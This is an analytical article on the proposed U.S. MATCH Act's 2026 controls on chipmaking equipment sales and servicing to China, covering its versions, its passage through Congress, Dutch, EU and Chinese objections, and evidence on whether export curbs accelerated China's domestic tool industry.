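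As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) lists all equipment that already needs a licence for China and adds all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would end the distinctions between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres that Washington and The Hague have argued over since 2023. The bill also lists three kinds of etching and deposition tools, including cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. Officials would have to add any other tool or component that American law can reach and that China doesn't make in high volume at comparable quality.

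Components matter because a Chinese company could buy them to build its own scanner. Baumgartner's rewritten text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), directs officials to consider DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

The factory restrictions cover any plant in China that makes advanced chips, roughly the class that American rules have targeted since October 2022. They also cover plants that belong to certain companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes this shift from single factories to whole firms. In the original House and Senate bills, the companies are Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment.

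For covered factories, the bill restricts every item that American export law can control, so ASML could not sell them even dry DUV scanners. It could still sell dry scanners to other Chinese factories. Plants in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's and TSMC's, are exempt if they stay foreign-owned.

### The 150 days

As introduced in the House, the bill would work as follows:

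1. The Commerce and State Departments have 60 days from enactment to list the equipment and factories.
2. They start talks with allied governments at once, and brief Congress on progress within 90 days.
3. By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or name the countries that don't.
4. If any country falls short, Washington must extend American controls to the equipment that country exports to China.
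5. Officials may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps and the Defense and Energy Departments agree.
6. If an ally adopts matching controls later, Washington may lift its own. If the ally then weakens them, Washington must restore its controls within 60 days.

The Commerce Department would have to act in step 4 but could choose how. The rewritten House text lists several methods. The department could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, or withdraw the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan have had since December 2024. It could instead restrict the use of American components, which for ASML would mean the light sources from San Diego. It could also rely on General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that forbids anyone from servicing or otherwise dealing in an item they know is involved in an export violation. The department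 would also have to write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers, including ASML's Fouquet, to explain the new rules and the penalties.

Washington could already do much of this, and Chiu argues that existing US export rules also offer a way to address servicing. The MATCH Act would remove the option of not acting, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* is right to emphasize that. Lawmakers have some reason to distrust the Commerce Department, which gave up its affiliates rule for a trade deal with Beijing in 2025.

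The Senate bill relies more on persuasion. Its sponsors say the most sustainable route is a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" for allies. Before Washington could impose controls on a country, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security.

Any deadline also gives Chinese factories time to stock up. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, and an extension would run to 28 August. Officials who grant the extension must tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but Chinese buyers have known about the bill since April.

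### What changed between versions

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House rewrite, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of listed equipment to China | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, no set policy |
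| Immersion DUV | All machines | All machines | All machines, in different words |
| Factories covered because of their owner | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | Much the same | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US controls already applied, and Chinese toolmakers |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Under a policy of denial, officials refuse licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, but an applicant can try to persuade them otherwise. If a rule requires a licence but sets no policy for deciding applications, officials could do anything from approving them routinely to refusing them all.

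The rewritten House bill no longer mentions immersion machines, but its effect on them is the same. It refers instead to an entry for scanners in the American control list and removes the part of that entry that concerns overlay. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* confirmed that the reduced bill still contained a new countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines, and attributed the cuts to pushback from allies and American technology companies. The rewrite also dropped the separate mention of cryogenic etching and a list of fifteen Chinese companies in the findings, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which builds scanners.

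The version that negotiators prepared for the annual defence bill seems to combine the House and Senate texts. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it gives allies 150 days, as the Senate bill does. But companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas the Senate bill would have required officials to refuse permission.

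This is a large concession, because a servicing ban could damage production at factories that already have all the machines they need. Under a licence requirement, the Commerce Department could block servicing, approve it, or agree to allow it as part of the next deal with Beijing. A president who wanted good relations with China could make the servicing clause almost meaningless. But the requirement would also give Washington bargaining power that it would lose by imposing an outright ban.

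### What American toolmakers want

The largest American makers of chipmaking equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Washington already forbids them to service restricted equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so. ChinaTalk regards this gap as the bill's most important target. FDD Action endorsed the bill for closing the "allied gap", and the Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* gives the same reason. Ricketts said the status quo "puts American companies last".

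American toolmakers would therefore like their foreign competitors to face the same limits, but they don't want more limits on themselves. The bill as introduced could have brought both, because its wider equipment list also covered American tools, such as those for cryogenic etching, where Lam competes with Tokyo Electron. The rewritten text gives the American companies some protection. Officials may not use the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied companies, and under a separate clause, nothing in the bill directs Washington to impose controls that allies don't match in practice.

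The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger against Tokyo Electron than against ASML. Applied and Lam compete with Tokyo Electron for the same orders, and KLA competes with ASML in measuring equipment. But no American company sells scanners for advanced chips, so none would win the scanner orders that ASML lost. American companies might even lose sales, because a Chinese factory that can't get scanners has less use for new etching and deposition machines. Fairness to American business is a reason to equalise the rules on etching tools and servicing, but does little to justify a ban on scanners.

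The sponsors' language also lends some support to Fouquet's charge of economic motives, though that doesn't weaken the security case. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the bill would ensure that "the next decade of growth in chip manufacturing" and its jobs go to the United States and its allies, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*.

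### The reply to the backfire argument

The most direct reply came from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on the day it approved the bill. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," Mast said, adding that it likely wouldn't be able to for years. He did not deny that China would try, but claimed it would take long enough to make the ban worthwhile. That is consistent with Fouquet's statements that China is about ten years behind, though hard to reconcile with his fear of a rival.

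Taken literally, Mast's first sentence is wrong. China already makes chips with hundreds of DUV scanners, and the ban wouldn't remove any of them. It would limit expansion and, if Washington refused the servicing licences, let the existing scanners deteriorate. But "can't make their own chips" overstates any plausible loss of output.

Ricketts has gone further than Mast. As the ban approached a vote in December, he maintained that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Fouquet predicts the opposite, arguing that a ban gives Chinese toolmakers eager customers. One provision of the bill could make Ricketts right by treating those toolmakers as covered factories. It would not stop them from gaining customers, but it would deny them foreign lenses, lasers and other parts, since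 in the words of the findings they "should not be permitted to utilize or benefit from" Western technology. This could work if Chinese scanners still depend on imported components that China can't soon replace; otherwise, the toolmakers would keep the customers and lose very little.

Under the original House and Senate bills, any company with a joint development or research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker would itself have become a restricted buyer. This would have discouraged chipmakers from helping to improve a domestic scanner, because they would have risked losing the Western equipment they could otherwise still buy. Read strictly, though, the clause could have covered almost every chipmaker in China, since most of them try out some domestic equipment. Chipmakers that were going to be restricted anyway would have had no reason to withhold their help. The rewritten House text omits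 the clause.

The sponsors' definition of a choke point would also restrict equipment only as long as China can't make something comparable. For restrictions to lift under the Senate bill, China must be able to meet 75% of the demand from all the countries the bill targets, and chipmakers elsewhere must be at least as willing to buy the Chinese tool as the market leader's. The odd result is that a Western company could return to the Chinese market only once a Chinese rival had matched it, when few customers would be left. Immersion scanners would stay restricted even then, until the law expired or Congress changed it, because they are listed by name or by control entry.

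The sponsors don't dispute Fouquet's point about demand. They are betting that the shortage of parts and experience will hold Chinese toolmakers back for longer than the new customers help them.

### From introduction to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. It later had 28 cosponsors in the House, 19 Republicans and 9 Democrats, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). But few bills of this kind get a vote of their own, and its backers soon looked to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

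By mid-July the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips were due to go into the Senate's manager's amendment to the defence bill, a package of additions put forward by the senators in charge of that bill. According to a news report that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks posted on 15 July, all three faced significant opposition in the technology industry, and the administration had not publicly taken a position. Democrats had just refused to open debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

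The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, apparently without the MATCH Act. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the Senate's bill had still not moved beyond the Armed Services Committee in mid-October. American Compass, a conservative research institute, joined the Foundation for American Innovation and the campaign group Heritage Action in a letter asking House leaders to accept the Senate's additions. The groups credited the current controls with "extraordinary benefits" but warned that these "may prove entirely inadequate" without stronger ones. American Compass described the Senate's version of the MATCH Act as stronger than the one the House committee had approved.

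In November, allegations that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China, some involving a company called Megaspeed, angered both parties. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that many Republicans now expected to pass tighter controls, possibly by a veto-proof margin. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House backing, to remove a chip measure from the defence bill.

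Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott then opened a televised hearing where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported all three bills and summed up the one on chipmaking machines as "don't send equipment to make those chips to China".

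The affair helped the MATCH Act mainly because the three bills were advancing together. Chip smuggling, though not evidence that the controls on scanners are failing, may support the view that machines are better to control than chips. But it also slightly weakens the case for tighter curbs on machines, because China doesn't need ASML's machines to make the chips it smuggles in.

Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, which now looks premature. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed amendment. He said it might miss the defence bill and slip to 2027. Gallego expected the pressure for restrictions to continue, and thought there was enough political support to keep limiting exports of advanced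 chip technology to China.

If Congress doesn't pass the MATCH Act before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They might not mind the new Senate, where the Republican Kevin Cramer already refers to Warren as chairman of the Banking Committee. But they would lose the chance to attach the act to this year's defence bill, which is the easiest way to get it past the White House. According to a European official cited by 葉, the White House calls the act an initiative of Congress alone. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, had talks planned in Washington for 9 and 10 December to try to stop it.

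## The Dutch, European and Chinese governments' objections

The Dutch government, the European Commission and China all oppose the MATCH Act in its present form, but for different reasons. The Dutch government says that it decides what Dutch companies may export. The Commission says allies should agree on controls through consultation. China's commerce ministry objects to the controls themselves. If the Dutch parliament freely passed the same ban, the Dutch and European objections would be much weaker, but China's would be almost unchanged. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has also argued that a ban would speed up Chinese innovation, an objection that doesn't depend on who imposes it.

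### The Dutch claim to decide

Hoogeveen, a Dutch member of parliament, asked the government about the bill in April. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma replied on 12 May that the government opposed the bill's reach over Dutch exports because each country is responsible for its own export controls. The government had already described its controls as country-neutral, case-by-case and not a ban. In the exchange, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), it derives these principles from EU law. A standing policy of refusing every Chinese application would break all three.

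The Netherlands therefore couldn't match the American controls just by adding machines to its list. It could get much the same result by refusing each Chinese application, as it has done with EUV. But a later Dutch government could start approving them without asking Washington, which the bill's sponsors want to prevent.

Sjoerdsma took his objections to Washington in June, where he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). The Dutch government's tone hardened in November, when the bill looked likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export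 controls* (2026) called this a formal rejection, though the government had by then held the position for six months.

Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection in Beijing on 25 November, after talks with Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. He told reporters that the most important thing was for Congress not to adopt the act, according to ANP's *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China* (2026). Beijing was an awkward place to say so, and the visit probably won the Dutch little support in Congress. But Berendsen also stressed that the Netherlands decides its own export controls, a principle that applies to Chinese as well as American pressure.

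The next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). That overstates the bill's restrictions, since ASML could still sell dry DUV machines to Chinese factories the bill doesn't cover. But ASML might still lose all its business in China if the Chinese government retaliated or customers there gave up on a supplier they could no longer rely on.

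Sjoerdsma also said that if Congress passed the act, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it", as Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. That request might succeed, because the version prepared for the defence bill leaves servicing licences to the Commerce Department. But the administration has traded away export controls before and would probably expect something in return.

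Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). He also planned to raise the act with President Trump at that month's G20 summit in Miami. Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar for his second mission to Washington, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026).

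The Dutch government objects on economic grounds as well as on sovereignty. In May Sjoerdsma warned of lost revenue, a weaker market position for Dutch chip companies and a less predictable climate for trade and investment. Money probably explains much of the campaign's intensity. Washington had already infringed on Dutch sovereignty in October 2023, when it claimed control over the NXT:1970i and 1980i, and the Dutch government eventually responded by requiring licences for those machines itself. But the MATCH Act threatens far more of ASML's business, including the servicing of machines that Chinese customers already own.

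Jetten argues that restricting ASML's access to world markets too much would only accelerate Chinese innovation. Sjoerdsma did not make this argument in his written answers of May and June. Jetten adds a prime minister's authority to Fouquet's warning but no new evidence. Like Fouquet, he has difficulty saying how much restriction is too much, which is more awkward for him because his country has restricted ASML's sales since 2019.

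### Support from Brussels, quiet from Tokyo

EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". The EU shares the American security aim, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), so his complaint is about coercion. Germany also has an industrial interest, because it is home to Zeiss and to Trumpf, which makes the lasers for ASML's EUV light sources.

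Šefčovič also said European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". This answers only part of the American complaint. Ricketts does allege leakage through front companies, but most of the sales the bill would stop are legal and can continue even if the controls work as intended. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

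If Congress passes the act anyway, the EU could do more than protest. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was already preparing for that. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but he wouldn't say which he might use.

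The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from obeying foreign laws that the EU lists. If the EU added the MATCH Act, a European court could in principle punish ASML for following it. But when the EU listed the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. Listing the MATCH Act would probably add the threat of European penalties to that of American ones without changing what ASML did.

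The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government instead of the company. It lets the EU respond to economic pressure on a member state with tariffs or limits on access to European markets. But the Commission may take about four months to examine a case, and member states then need some weeks to vote on whether coercion has occurred. If the Commission waited for the act to pass, Europe's countermeasures would probably come after the 150 days ended. The Commission could start earlier, since the instrument also covers threats.

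Japan's toolmakers face the same deadline. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's main targets, and Tokyo Electron could lose its servicing work in advanced Chinese factories. Yet Japan's government has said much less in public than the Dutch government, though it may be lobbying in private. Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands was in touch with other countries about the bill but that he couldn't give details because of diplomatic confidentiality.

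Japan has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with Washington. Its relations with China soured in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). In September it began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to deposit thin films, according to Chan and Yamaguchi's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (2026). Japan therefore needs American protection more than the Netherlands does and already suffers some of the retaliation the Dutch fear.

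Japan's decision matters more to the Dutch than Belgium's or Portugal's because Japan also makes chipmaking machines. If Japan adopted the American rules and the Netherlands refused, Washington would restrict ASML anyway, and the refusal would not save ASML any sales. If both refused, Washington would have to use its powers against two allies at once. That would be harder to defend, and Washington might accept a compromise instead.

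### China's objection and its new decrees

China's commerce ministry said it opposed any stretching of the concept of national security or abuse of export controls. It said the bill would seriously disrupt trade and chip supply chains if it became law, and that China would then take "necessary measures" to protect its companies. The Chinese news site 观察者网 quoted the statement in *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026).

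This objection is weak in principle because China also withholds goods on security grounds. China Daily said the June measures against Japan were meant to curb that country's "re-militarization". China has a better case against the bill's reach, which the Dutch government also objects to. The United States would forbid a Chinese factory and a Dutch company to trade with each other, even though it is not a party to the deal.

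The threat of countermeasures is partly routine. The ministry used very similar words on 17 November about American limits on remote access to AI chips, as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But China does sometimes act. After measures by two American agencies, it tightened exports of drone parts to the United States, put six American entities on a countermeasure list and opened a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers. The ministry called this "generally restrained" in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). These steps hit American interests, whereas ASML fears that China will punish a European company for obeying an American law.

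China gave itself new powers against foreign laws and sanctions in 2026. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, described one of the decrees to the Dutch parliament. It targets foreign laws that apply beyond their own country's borders and that the Chinese government believes break international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. The government may take countermeasures, which can also apply outside China. It has also announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws. According to IO+, the 2026 decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

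They add to the Blocking Rules that China's commerce ministry issued in 2021, which let it order people and companies in China not to comply with a foreign law that unjustifiably stops Chinese companies from trading with a third country. If a company complies anyway, a Chinese customer that suffers a loss can sue it for compensation. The MATCH Act closely fits this description, since it would be an American law stopping a Chinese chipmaker from dealing with a Dutch supplier.

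### A repair that one law forbids and another requires

Suppose the MATCH Act is in force and an immersion scanner breaks down at an advanced Chinese factory. ASML's service contract with the factory obliges it to repair the scanner, but the Commerce Department refuses its application for an American licence.

If ASML repairs the scanner in China, it breaks American law and risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its American light sources. Without those light sources it could build very few scanners, which would put its sales to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States at risk.

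If ASML refuses, the factory can claim breach of contract. Contracts for controlled equipment usually excuse a supplier if export law prevents it from doing the work, and a Dutch court would probably accept that defense. In China the defense might make things worse, because ASML would in effect be admitting that it broke the contract to comply with an American law. The factory could seek damages, and the government could put ASML and individual managers on its list. ASML's Chinese subsidiary, its local staff and its remaining sales of dry DUV machines would all be at risk.

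ASML would almost certainly comply with US restrictions, as European companies did with US sanctions on Iran. China accounts for about a fifth of its sales, while the United States can endanger nearly all of them. The Chinese decrees are therefore unlikely to get the scanner repaired, though they could make refusing to repair it more expensive.

How hard China would punish ASML is less clear. As long as Chinese factories can still buy dry DUV machines and get some servicing, Beijing has reason to be lenient, because driving ASML out would hurt them. If the ban ended nearly all of those sales and servicing, Beijing could punish ASML with little further harm to China. A stricter American law would also make Chinese retaliation more likely. Licences for routine repairs would reduce the risk on both sides.

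ASML would be in a better legal position if the Dutch government itself refused permission for the repair. The company would then be obeying Dutch law on Dutch exports, which is harder to call foreign interference in its dealings with China. ASML might therefore be safer from Chinese penalties if the Netherlands adopted the controls as its own, as the MATCH Act calls for. This would not guarantee protection, because Beijing could still treat a new Dutch ban as an American measure. When the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i in September 2024, China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and blamed American coercion, Reuters reported.

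Dutch members of parliament have twice asked Sjoerdsma about this problem. In April, Hoogeveen asked whether a servicing ban would amount to forced breach of contract, and a later question was about the risk of legal claims against ASML and its suppliers. Both times Sjoerdsma described the bill's licence requirement for repairs but did not address the contracts.

### Raw materials

IO+ reports that China is also expected to retaliate by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. China dominates the refining of gallium and germanium, used in specialised chips and optics, and of rare earths, used in the strongest permanent magnets. Scanners use such magnets to move wafers quickly and precisely, so ASML's supply chain would be at risk.

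China has used these materials in earlier disputes over chips and trade:

- In July 2023, days after the Dutch government announced its controls on immersion scanners, China said exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences.
- In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington expanded its Entity List.
- In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it began to require licences for seven rare earths. Carmakers outside China soon ran short of magnets.
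- In October 2025 it announced licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, with special scrutiny of equipment for advanced chips. It suspended the plan a month later, in the trade deal that also led Washington to suspend its affiliates rule.

China's export-control plan of October 2025 is the most relevant to ASML. It copied the American method of controlling a foreign product through one ingredient, so a Dutch scanner with Chinese rare earths in its magnets could have needed Beijing's permission to be shipped to Taiwan. China gave up the plan in return for a concession, so the threat had some bargaining value.

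China has also retaliated against the Netherlands in particular. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers soon warned that they might have to stop production for lack of cheap chips. The Dutch government suspended its intervention in November.

A long Chinese embargo would have the same weakness that Fouquet sees in the American curbs, because buyers who lose a supplier pay for new mines and refineries elsewhere. But those take years to build, and a shortage of magnets can stop a factory within weeks, so China could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

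### The American reply

If Washington acted alone over Dutch objections, its legal basis would be the US technology, software or components in the machines, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). This argument is reasonable for the light sources, since a country that sells an important component may set conditions on where it goes.

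The US claim to jurisdiction is much weaker when the only American link is a chip in the scanner that came from a factory with American equipment. The foreign direct product rule treats that link as enough. By that reasoning, the Netherlands could claim control over almost every advanced AI chip Nvidia sells, because ASML's machines printed them. Few in Washington would accept a Dutch minister deciding whether Nvidia may sell to China. Dutch critics cited by IO+ regard ASML as Europe's strongest geopolitical lever and complain that the government hasn't used it. They also point out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which makes it harder to present the bill as purely a security measure.

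In response to such objections, Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that the United States and the Netherlands share a security interest, and that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. Sjoerdsma accepts that the security interest is shared. He told parliament that the Netherlands shares its partners' concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, and described the Dutch approach as "surgical". The Netherlands already restricts ASML's exports, so the two governments are arguing over how much further the restrictions should go and who should decide.

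Supporters of a deadline can also point to how long allies have taken to agree. The first Dutch order took effect nearly eleven months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch order matching the American rules of October 2023 also came almost eleven months after them. A 150-day deadline would have expired less than halfway through each period. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for such agreements, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it is of little use for new controls on China, and Šefčovič's consultation would need a smaller group.

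The first delay did more harm than the second, however, because ASML could still ship its best immersion scanners to China. During the second, the American rule already covered the relevant machines when they were bound for advanced factories, so waiting for the Dutch probably did Washington little harm.

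## Whether the curbs caused China's effort

Fouquet's warning should worry Congress only if curbs lead China to build scanners it wouldn't otherwise have built, or to build them faster. If they don't, the MATCH Act can't make that problem worse. The question is how much later, if at all, China would have had its own machines if sales had continued.

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the curbs, and it isn't obvious which curbs to leave out of the comparison. Washington might never have restricted a Chinese technology company, or it might have cut off Huawei but left chipmaking tools alone. Congress faces the narrower choice of whether to add the MATCH Act to today's rules, but nearly all the evidence comes from the curbs of 2018 to 2024. Even if those sped China up a good deal, another one might add little.

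### The programmes that came first

Platonov and Zheng (2021), in *Deep Dive*, date China's lithography effort to 2002. That year the government added lithography to its main high-technology programme, the 863 Program, and the state-owned Shanghai Electric Group founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) to build scanners. In 2006 a fifteen-year science plan made chipmaking equipment one of sixteen national projects. The government told every company in this "02 Special Project" to supply its most advanced lithography technology exclusively to SMEE. It also gave large grants. U-Precision, which makes the stages that carry the wafer, received 321 million yuan in 2019, more than two and a half times its revenue.

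Much larger sums followed in 2014, when the government set up a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. Its first round was 138.7 billion yuan ($20.6 billion), according to Japan's economy ministry, METI. By 2017 local governments had their own chip funds, with budgets of around 333 billion yuan. Most of the Big Fund's first round went to chip factories, but some went to toolmakers, including the etching company AMEC in 2015.

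In September 2015, the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020, make immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Gregory Allen lists these targets in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* and argues that no change in Western policy would persuade China to give up its goal.

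Allen is surely right about the goal, but the toolmakers' customers didn't share it until about 2018. Chinese-made tools had only 10 to 15% of the Chinese market before the curbs tightened, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar and two colleagues. The share was even lower in lithography. SMEE had worked on lithography for nineteen years by 2021, but its income from machines for chip production came mainly from the simplest type.

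The US also had export controls during this period. Allen notes that it reserved the most advanced equipment for its allies and let China buy older models, with the limit moving forward as the technology did. That is close to the generation gap Fouquet now proposes, so the years from 2002 to 2018 are the best available test of his idea. The policy half worked, in that Chinese chipmakers kept buying from ASML even though the Chinese state paid for a rival throughout.

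However, they didn't always prefer the foreign machine. SMEE also makes coarser lithography machines for packaging, the stage when finished chips get their casings and connections. By 2021 it held over 80% of the Chinese market for these machines, by Platonov and Zheng's count, and no ban had forced its customers to switch. Continued sales of foreign machines can hold back a Chinese rival while its product is clearly worse, but probably not for much longer than that.

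### What changed after 2018

CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* describes April 2018 as the decisive moment for China's leaders. The US barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and ZTE had to stop most of its business within weeks. ZTE had nothing to do with lithography, but the leaders took the episode as a warning about foreign suppliers in general, so ASML's own reliability can't have reassured them much.

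The memory chipmaker YMTC reacted the same way. In 2019 it and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its production, and it formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Allen points out that no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was protecting itself against a possible cut-off. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC now wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese, though it still needs foreign ones for its advanced storage chips.

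State funding also grew. The Big Fund's second round, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. Fortune (2024) suggested that American pressure and the success of some Chinese chip companies might both have motivated the third round. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, finds that most of the fund's investments in toolmakers came in the second round. That timing is consistent with a reaction to the US action against ZTE, but also with a government that built chip factories first and then turned to the equipment they use.

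The most suggestive event in lithography is the founding of Aishengna in August 2023, weeks after the Dutch government announced its limits on immersion scanners. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company with 7 billion yuan of registered capital, and it has since started to produce an immersion scanner, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But one of the shareholders is Shanghai Electric's parent company, and Aishengna took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The curbs may well have prompted this reorganisation, although the owner and many of the engineers were already in place.

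Research spending gives less support to the idea that the curbs started a boom. Allen found that research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that the early curbs increased China's interest in domestic tools without depriving toolmakers of foreign parts, while the curbs of 2022 and 2023 cut off those parts when that interest was already near its peak. He also says chipmakers may have spent their money stockpiling foreign machines. Another possible explanation is that percentage growth usually slows as companies get bigger. The figures also leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which are among the companies most involved in lithography.

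### Chinese tools in Chinese factories

The most often quoted figure comes from *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026), which puts the Chinese-made share of tools installed in 2025 at 35%, up from about 25% a year earlier. Shivakumar and colleagues compare both figures with the 10 to 15% share before the curbs and conclude that the curbs achieved what decades of industrial policy had not.

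Part of that jump probably comes from a change in how the share is measured. The Chinese research firm JW Insights puts the domestic share at 35% by installation but only about 23% by the value of the year's purchases, according to 이 (2026), in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures describe the same tools, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average imported one. That is plausible because scanners are among the most expensive machines in a factory and nearly all are foreign. By value, the share has still roughly doubled since 2021.

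The table combines two measures. The world figures are from CSET, and the figures for Chinese purchases are from the research firm MIR, as reported by ifeng.

| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 | 2024 | Chinese share of China's purchases, 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools for making chips on the wafer | – | – | 10% | 21% |
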